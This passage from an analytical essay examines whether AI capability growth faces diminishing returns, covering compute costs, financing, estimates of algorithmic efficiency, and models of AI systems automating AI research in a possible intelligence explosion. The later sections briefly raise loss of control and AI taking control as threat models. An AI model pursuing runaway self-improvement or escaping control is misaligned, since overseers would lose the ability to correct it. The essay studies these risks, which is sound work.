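At constant prices, ten times as much compute costs ten times as much money. The table starts with a $1 billion run and uses an exponent of 0.154, from Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit. The last column assumes that compute per dollar improves for a decade at 30% a year, the historical rate for AI chips.

| Compute | Cost at constant prices | Reducible loss remaining | Cost ten years later |
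|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 100% | $0.07 billion |
| 10 times | $10 billion | 70% | $0.7 billion |
| 100 times | $100 billion | 49% | $7 billion |
| 1,000 times | $1,000 billion | 35% | $73 billion |

Developers therefore pay $99 billion more to halve the reducible loss once. On this fit, halving it again would bring the cost to about $8 trillion. Waiting a decade for cheaper chips would reduce the cost by more than a factor of ten.

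Building the machines costs more than using them for one run. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so the 6 gigawatts needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2.6 orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4, would cost about $230 billion. This is within reach of present spending, since total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, enough to build four such facilities every year, though it would be an extraordinary sum for one company. A run ten times larger, with the same chips, would be out of reach because it would require $2.3 trillion, more than two years of investment by the entire industry.

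The companies that pay for most new AI compute already spend nearly all the cash their operations generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter (*AI data centers*). Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing, selling new shares or higher revenue.

Borrowing to buy compute has been easier than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Most of the money pays for chips. A separate company borrows it, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers part of the loss on $30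 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion that had no guarantee and would be repaid last.

Epoch AI infers that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next few years, and the lenders behind the chip deal hope to fund more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. But the deal depended on suppliers that profit when AI companies expand, and it may be hard to repeat at ten times the scale. If AI revenue disappointed, the borrowers and their guarantors would get into financial trouble at the same time. An article in The Information argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck, and cites a projection that would require almost $7 trillion of investment by 2030. The article draws on a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, who have their own reasons to stress how scarce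 capital is.

### When growth might slow

In the discussion thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord argued that every kind of compute scaling needs exponentially growing inputs to deliver steady gains, so each can last only for a limited time. He expected companies to keep using all of them, in a balance of perhaps three parts pretraining to one part reinforcement learning and two parts inference, with pretraining's share falling as good text ran short. His forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027 does not depend on money running out. It is about useful ability rather than chips, so the continued growth of data centres in 2026 doesn't contradict it.

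Epoch AI gives a different reason to expect slower growth around the end of the decade. The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips because they have been taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which it can't grow much. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or around 8% of the present world economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

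If spending stops rising, growth in compute eventually falls towards the pace at which chips improve. At 30% a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes almost nine years instead of about a year and a half. The slowdown would be gradual, because a constant budget keeps adding chips to the existing stock for several years. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, doubling a model's time horizon through scale alone takes about a year at recent growth rates, but would take nearly six at the pace of chip improvement. A threshold expected in 2032 might then move to the 2040s or later.

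Those who expect a longer boom point to revenue. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter, while news reports put its annualized revenue at $65 billion at the end of July. So at Anthropic, at least, revenue was enough to cover compute, before other costs.

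Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue totals are not directly comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share. Growth may have slowed during the year, since the combined revenue rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The generative AI market brings in about $200 billion a year, a fifth of what companies invest in AI infrastructure, although some of that infrastructure runs older services such as advertising.

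You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a reasonable forecast. Either revenue growth slows within six years, or AI transforms the economy and the usual limits on spending no longer hold.

OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both triple each year, and suggests that the growth in compute drives the growth in revenue. Ord doubts this, because revenue would then have to rise in almost exact proportion to compute, year after year, despite changes in technology and competition. He thinks it more likely that rising revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. As long as revenue rises for any reason, it can pay for more compute, so the distinction matters for premise 4 only if revenue stalls. In that case, Ord's view implies that buying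 more chips won't restart its growth.

Governments or the companies themselves could also slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the main trends would continue until 2030, but listed tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons they might not. OpenAI's delays to Astra in 2026 were too short to have much effect by themselves. When compute is growing fourfold a year, a two-month delay sets growth back by about a tenth of an order of magnitude, and builders keep installing chips in the meantime. A pause would reduce N only if it lasted long enough to stop construction.

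### How far the remaining increases go

Epoch AI estimates that training runs in 2030 could use 2.6 orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4 did. Its estimates based on power limits range from 1.3 orders more, the low end for a single site, to 3.6, the high end for several sites. After 2030, cheaper chips alone would add slightly more than one order per decade. Scaling alone would therefore take generations to produce a danger that needed ten more orders of magnitude, but it might produce one that needed two in only a few years.

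The effect of 2.6 more orders of magnitude of compute depends on the measure. Under the original DeepMind fit, reducible loss would fall by about 60%. Time horizons would be about 15 times as long if Whitfill and colleagues' exponent holds that far beyond the models they measured. Political messages would shift opinion by about four more percentage points at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found across all their models. The LessWrong estimate of 50 IQ points per order of magnitude implies a gain of 130 points, whereas the lower bound from offline IQ tests implies about 40 to 50.

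## What do algorithmic gains add?

The estimate that training runs could grow by another 2.6 orders of magnitude by 2030 counts only physical compute. Developers also improve their methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same performance. These savings multiply the effect of every new chip, as critics of the argument from logarithmic returns point out. But if returns are logarithmic, multiplying compute by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the score.

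### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute C times an efficiency A, which is 1 in whatever base year one chooses. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines A by the compute that better methods save, so a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute triples A. Under logarithmic returns,

S = a + b log(AC) = a + b log C + b log A

A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore adds b points to the score, exactly as a tenfold increase in compute does.

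In his essay on the scaling paradox for Forethought, Ord uses Epoch AI's estimates that compute grows fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third each year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. If b is 10, extra compute adds 6.0 points a year and better algorithms add 4.8. The score rises almost twice as fast as it would from compute alone, but still in a straight line. Over ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 60 billion and the score would rise by 108 points.

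Loss behaves similarly. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by 19%, and a 12-fold increase in effective compute lowers it by 32%. If effective compute grew 12-fold every year, 15% of the reducible loss would remain after five years, compared with 34% under fourfold annual growth. Returns would still diminish under the faster growth, with loss falling by 32% of the original reducible amount in the first year, 22% in the second and 15% in the third.

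In the comparison of G/b with N, let M be the number of tenfold gains in efficiency still to come. Developers then fall short of a dangerous threshold when

G / b > N + M

Scaling alone sets M to zero by definition. For AI development as a whole, M could matter more than N.

### A constant that keeps falling

Ord accepts the 12-fold figure but denies that better algorithms improve how quality scales with resources. If better results took exponentially more compute before, they still do a year later, only with a constant factor a third as large. He points out that computer scientists would not be impressed by researchers who kept lowering the constant factor of an exponential-time algorithm.

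The algebra supports him. The physical compute needed for a score S is

C = 10^((S − a)/b) / A

Efficiency, A, divides the expression but doesn't change its exponential part. If b is 10, another 10 points still take ten times as much compute, however large A becomes.

A one-time gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) does little to offset the exponential growth in compute needed for higher scores, but gains by the same factor every year cancel it. If A triples every year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by two-thirds every year, and over a decade it falls 59,000-fold. A target that needs 100,000 times today's compute would come within reach of today's budget in about ten and a half years.

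Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, works out what happens when the physical resources stay fixed. He separates the compute in a scaling law from the energy it takes to carry out, and counts better chips and software alike as gains in efficiency. If developers use the same amount of energy every year and efficiency doubles d times a year, the compute they have accumulated after t years is

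C(t) = C₀ (1 + (2^(dt) − 1) / (d ln 2))

where C₀ is one year's compute at the starting efficiency. The table applies this formula over ten years, again with an exponent of 0.154.

| Growth in efficiency | Accumulated compute | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 times | 69% |
| Doubles every two years | 90 times | 50% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 347 times | 41% |
| Triples every year | 54,000 times | 19% |

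With no gains in efficiency, halving the reducible loss would take 89 years instead of ten. Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency. His formula shows how much these doublings would help, but not whether researchers can keep achieving them, perhaps with the help of AI systems. The past rates he cites vary widely. The training compute needed to reach one image-recognition standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

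### Has any method changed the exponent?

Computer scientists have often improved an algorithm's asymptotic complexity, which is how the work grows as the problem gets bigger, rather than just lowering a constant. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) surveyed families of algorithms and recorded when these improvements happened. In the 1970s, researchers improved the complexity of 34% of the families already known. The rate fell in later decades, possibly because some algorithms were already optimal or because researchers had already found the easy improvements. The equivalent for a language model would be a method that raised the exponent of its scaling law.

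Two participants in a LessWrong discussion agreed that this hadn't happened, but drew different conclusions. They were commenting on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, in which the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue against the idea that AI would take control through superior long-term strategy. Edelman said published results showed that architecture had only a minimal effect on the exponent. His main example was Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. If he is right, a fixed multiple of compute could make up for a worse architecture. He added that he had seen few examples and asked for evidence to the contrary.

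Paul Christiano replied that he, too, usually thinks of research as producing multiplicative savings in compute. He conservatively guessed that doubling research effort cuts the compute needed to a quarter. Savings that large could allow explosive growth until the returns to research started to fall much faster. So someone can agree with Ord that research only lowers a constant and still expect very rapid progress.

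Later experiments suggest that the exponent has changed. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes on the same web text. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 nats from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

| Design | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
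|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer improved the exponent a good deal. Later changes to the Transformer, such as better activation functions and a new way of encoding word position, barely affected it, and the choice between two common optimizers also made little difference. So Ord's description fits most of the innovations tested but not the most important one, the Transformer itself.

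When exponents differ, the saving depends on scale. If an LSTM uses compute C, a Transformer can match it with an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), so the saving grows as

C / C^(0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29-fold at 2.5. The switch to the Transformer greatly reduced the compute needed for each halving of the reducible loss. But the Transformer's loss still follows a power law, so each halving takes the same multiple of compute as the last.

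These experiments were small, and the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that years of tuning went into Transformers and that similar work might improve LSTMs. The exponent also varies more between studies than between the designs in the table. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154 came from different text and a different tokenizer, which fits the earlier evidence that the data determine much of the slope. If so, better data might raise the exponent further, but nobody has shown this for the largest models.

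### How researchers measure efficiency

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to choose a level of performance and see how much less compute newer models need to reach it. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and found a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential system from 2012. Their result depends on the level they chose. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to add little. Early methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case almost all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

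A statistical model can use more of the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the DeepMind formula for loss and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of text D with effective versions that grow each year:

N_eff = N e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model appeared, Y₀ is the base year, and n and d come from fitting the equation to past models. Compute is proportional to N times D, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(n + d) a year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, and 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

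The model assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any one time. In practice, developers with more compute may also have better methods, and the fit can't separate the two. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

Other estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and a figure of about threefold from a study of open models. The second figure is weaker support for the threefold estimate than it would otherwise be, because the study worked from falling prices rather than training compute.

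A later team used benchmarks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, rated 179 models on 38 tests with the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, though in different units. They then fitted

ability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the methods and data. This is the formula for logarithmic returns, and ability did appear to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because each generation used one set of methods. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher than GPT-4, a gap equivalent to about 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute.

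Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. With k at 0.168, that rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, so efficiency grew roughly sixfold a year. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year in total, so on this estimate better methods and data account for about half of the progress.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. Efficiency grows fourfold a year with the k from LLaMA 2 alone, and 20-fold with the k from LLaMA 3.1. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also warn that better methods might change k itself, which would make the rate depend on the scale at which it is measured. They didn't have enough data to test this.

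The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published much higher figures in the post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, picks out those that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell 16-fold a year at the median level of ability, and 60-fold a year in an average weighted by the author's judgement.

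Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know what is possible and can learn from the leader's model. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because they wanted to measure something else.

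A LessWrong comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* says that annual falls of 16- to 26-fold in the cost of reaching a benchmark score are reasonable or slightly high, but that they overestimate algorithmic progress. Newer models are more likely to have learned the test questions or been trained for benchmarks. Many also reason for longer, which moves part of the cost from training to use. The author expected a figure of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

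Epoch AI's review found estimates of algorithmic gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is around 10-fold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a judgement based on poor evidence, because outsiders rarely know how much compute developers use for post-training.

### Better data or larger runs?

A tenfold gain every year is hard to reconcile with how models have changed. At that rate, algorithms would have improved nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet Epoch AI observes that the two models' algorithms don't look very different. Part of the problem may be that "algorithmic progress" usually means any improvement that compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this usage is misleading because much of that improvement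 comes from better data.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with different combinations of methods and text published between 2019 and 2025. The newest text reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold when the methods stayed the same, while the newest methods reduced it only 3.7-fold when the text stayed the same. From the oldest combination to the newest, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. If the two gains had been independent, they would have multiplied to 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, in which changes that together should have reduced compute 21.7-fold reduced it only 7.9-fold. Adding up the logarithms of separate improvements can therefore overstate M.

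Patel and Han suggest that many new methods are valuable because they make very large runs possible, a benefit their small runs couldn't measure. They also suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. There is also a limit to how much selection can help, because most of the collections they tested were parts of the same web archive.

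The other explanation is that compute itself produced much of the apparent progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the compute of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Saving at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 times |
| Dividing compute better between model and text | 3.7 times |
| Other innovations | 2.6 times |

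Measured logarithmically, the first two rows make up 88% of the total, and both gains grow with compute at this scale. For a very small run of 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20. By comparison, Moore's law would have made hardware about 32 times as efficient over ten years.

This makes the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If a company used the same modern Transformer every year and kept enlarging its training runs, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it wouldn't rise at all relative to the previous year's Transformer. A comparison with the LSTM could therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything for years.

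The extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude and is very sensitive to the exponents. If the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives a total between 485-fold and 36,000-fold, compared with the original 3,360-fold. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to think scale matters even more than these results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, while two other studies estimate savings of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with compute.

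If gains depend on scale, N and M are not independent. When growth in compute slows, existing methods stop becoming more valuable, and methods that work only at larger scales may remain undiscovered. The main reply to the argument from logarithmic returns would then itself depend on continued scaling. Epoch AI points to a recent year in which models improved without much growth in training compute as evidence that gains do not depend entirely on scale. It considers better data the more likely cause of that improvement.

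The next table shows what each estimate would add to effective compute if it held for five years.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Orders of magnitude in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 times | 1.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 1.6 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 2.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 3.9 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 6.0 |
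| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 8.9 |

The MIRI rates measure how quickly others reach an existing level, so they shouldn't be added to the growth of the largest runs. By the other estimates, efficiency would add 1.0 to 3.9 orders of magnitude to the 2.6 that physical compute might provide by 2030. The total would fall short of a threshold four orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4 at the lowest rate, but go well past it at the highest.

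### Who reaches a threshold, and when

Efficiency also affects how many people can build a dangerous system. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training: more actors can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each actor can reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect). Cheaper training therefore spreads existing capabilities without necessarily ending the leaders' advantage, because leaders use the same savings to reach higher performance.

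Access to a given capability can widen quickly as training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These price drops reflect cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

By the formula for effective compute, a follower with 1/r of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after log r / log h years if efficiency grows h-fold a year for both. A follower with a hundredth of the compute takes 4.2 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, 2.6 years if sixfold and 1.1 years if 60-fold. If both keep their compute constant and returns are logarithmic with b = 10, the leader stays 20 points ahead.

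Pilz and colleagues infer that the largest investors will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, so their testing and release decisions matter most at that stage. Later, governments have to prepare for many more actors with the same capabilities. The largest investors may be able to help by using their better models for defence, for example to detect cyberattacks. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. Even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Some dangerous tools may also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

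Pilz and colleagues assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves. That assumption doesn't hold for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced o1. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek as a developer that seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. General efficiency gains of threefold a year would cut the compute needed by only 31% in four months, so they can't explain a large saving in that time, but learning from a rival's results or its model's output could.

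One case doesn't establish a typical lag, and matching o1 on reasoning tests doesn't mean that open models catch up equally fast in cyberattack or biology. But if the lag is often a matter of months, restricting access to a dangerous model gives defenders only months to repair software or prepare in other ways. If one malicious group could cause the harm, the date when an open model reaches the threshold may matter more than the date when the leading developer does. But the leading developer's own system could be enough to cause a loss of control, and the lag would give no protection against that.

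Efficiency gains also weaken legal limits on training compute. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24 about two years later. Forethought argues that such limits would last longer if most gains appear only at large scale, because a developer held below the limit couldn't benefit from them. Trying to suppress new algorithms while training runs keep growing would work less well, since even a clumsy version of a method like the Transformer would stand out at a large enough scale.

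## Can AI research by AI outrun diminishing returns?

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems take over that research, each efficiency gain will also enlarge the workforce looking for the next one, because the same chips can run more copies of a more efficient model. This feedback might make M, the number of tenfold efficiency gains still to come, grow very quickly.

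### The return on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the debate over an intelligence explosion depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system can work on better algorithms or faster computers, which make its successor more capable, and the successor can do the same. How much capability each round of this work adds is an open question.

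Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Here k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. The reaction keeps growing if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons arrived with a delay, and without that delay the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that delay matters as well as k, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium. An AI system that had to wait for new chip factories would improve much more slowly than one that could rewrite its own software.

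For the case where k is below 1, Yudkowsky gives an argument in which a system that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back log w. With logarithms to base 10, a million units return 6. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the return to log 1,000,006, or 6.000003, so the process stops almost at once. In this scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. The opposite case relies on human evolution, because *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky admits that this summary of evolution is greatly oversimplified.

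He lists the progress of chess programs among the evidence people cite, and notes that they disagree about how to interpret it. He proposes that each side write down its formula for the returns, so that some of the formulas could be proven wrong by checking them against history. The history of chess ratings fits the logarithmic formula well, but people wrote those programs, and a program that played better chess was no better at programming. The ratings are therefore evidence about how much extra computation improves performance, and only indirectly about reinvestment.

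The logarithmic argument also adds the return to the original work, but better software multiplies that work. If a model needs half as much computation for the same thinking, the same chips can do twice as much thinking.

### When does each doubling come sooner?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) builds a model on this multiplication. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and Q all the research that anyone has done on it so far. The model assumes that

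A ∝ Q^r

so r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Doubling A then takes 2^(1/r) times the cumulative research, which means that each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

Now suppose that hardware is fixed and AI systems do all the research. The workforce is proportional to A, so it doubles with every doubling of software. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

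time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the ratio is then below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1.

Forethought gives an example in which a single AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems need only a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each doubling is enough faster than the last that an infinite number of them would take only eight months in total.

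The next table shows how sharply the outcome depends on r, assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Doublings took about six months when Forethought made its estimate.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years | 87,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 91 years |
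| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

If r stayed constant, efficiency in the last two rows would become infinite within five months. Real software has limits, so r must fall eventually, and the rows apply only until it does.

### Explosive efficiency, logarithmic ability

The score from the earlier formula, S = a + b log C + b log A, depends on efficiency only through its logarithm. With r below 1, efficiency grows as a power of time, so the score rises only as the logarithm of time. With r equal to 1, efficiency grows exponentially and the score rises in a straight line. With r above 1, the model reaches infinity at some date t*, and on the way there

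A ∝ (t* − t)^(−r/(r − 1))

For r = 1.5 the exponent is −3, so efficiency rises a thousandfold each time the remaining wait shrinks to a tenth. In the table's example, the whole process takes about 147 days. If b is 10 points, the score has risen 30 points with 15 days left, 60 points with a day and a half left, and 90 points with three and a half hours left. A training run that takes weeks would interrupt the process long before the end. Under logarithmic returns, even an intelligence explosion would probably bring a large but finite gain in ability.

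Research speed here depends on how many copies the hardware can run, so the logarithm doesn't slow the loop. Felten got slower growth, like T log T, because he assumed that research speed rises only as the logarithm of the machines' intelligence.

Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* claims that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, into a year or less. Five orders of magnitude would add 50 points to the score at 10 points each. They would add 250 IQ points by the LessWrong estimate, or 75 to 100 at the lower rate from offline IQ tests. M would contribute five tenfold increases in the time physical compute takes to contribute less than one.

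If the gain reduced the compute needed to run the original system, the developer could instead run 100,000 times as many copies of it on the same chips.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r before AI systems do the research, one can compare how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's estimates and adds its own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

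| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought considers the computer vision estimate the most relevant, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 is too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 1. The estimate in the last row is a 28% annual improvement in the median algorithm divided by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, and Forethought warns against taking it seriously. The chess figure implies that a loop of self-improving chess programs would have slowed down.

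Based on this evidence, Forethought's initial best guess is that r is about 1 to 4 for AI software. It allows up to a doubling of r for improvements that stack on top of better training, such as faster ways to run a model, and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains all came while hardware was growing and the model assumes fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and are as large as the differences they are meant to resolve. Christiano's earlier guess, that doubling research effort cuts the compute needed to a quarter, corresponds to an r of 2.

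A value of r below 1 wouldn't rule out a dangerous burst of progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency grows 32-fold in about 300 days. Forethought thinks AI capacity was already growing about this fast from hardware, spending and software together, but this growth would start from systems able to do all AI research.

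### Are harder ideas enough to stop it?

Economists have found that ideas become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), whose evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors implies that steady progress takes ever more research. Thorstad relies on the same tendency.

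Harder ideas don't by themselves put r below 1. In the standard model, new discoveries per year are proportional to R^λ A^φ, where R is research effort, λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and φ (phi) measures how much past progress helps or hinders. Ideas get harder to find, in the sense that steady growth needs more and more effort, whenever φ is below 1. The value of r is

r = λ / (1 − φ)

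If λ is 1, then r is 2 when φ is 0.5, and 0.5 when φ is −1. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the feedback loop accelerates only in the first. Computer chips, for example, have taken more and more researchers to improve, yet Forethought estimates that r is about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. It says these figures may be somewhat too high.

The evidence on AI research has become less favourable to an explosion. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Research effort may also be growing faster than the usual estimates assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal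 coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress took much more research effort than those estimates counted, r is lower than they implied.

Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to producing major results within a few years, partly because they are very persistent and can find opportunities that people missed. The comparison is reasonable for work such as making code run faster. It is weaker for new training methods, because checking a proof takes little compute, while testing a training method may require training a large model.

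### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection to the model is that researchers need compute for experiments as well as time to think. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments and other development work took the rest. If the amount of hardware stayed fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

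Suppose research effort is proportional to L^s E^(1 − s), where L is the amount of AI labour, E is the number of experiments and s is between 0 and 1. If E can't grow, doubling L multiplies research effort by only 2^s, and the ratio between successive doubling times becomes 2^(1/r − s). Progress then accelerates only if r is greater than 1/s, which is 2 when s is one half.

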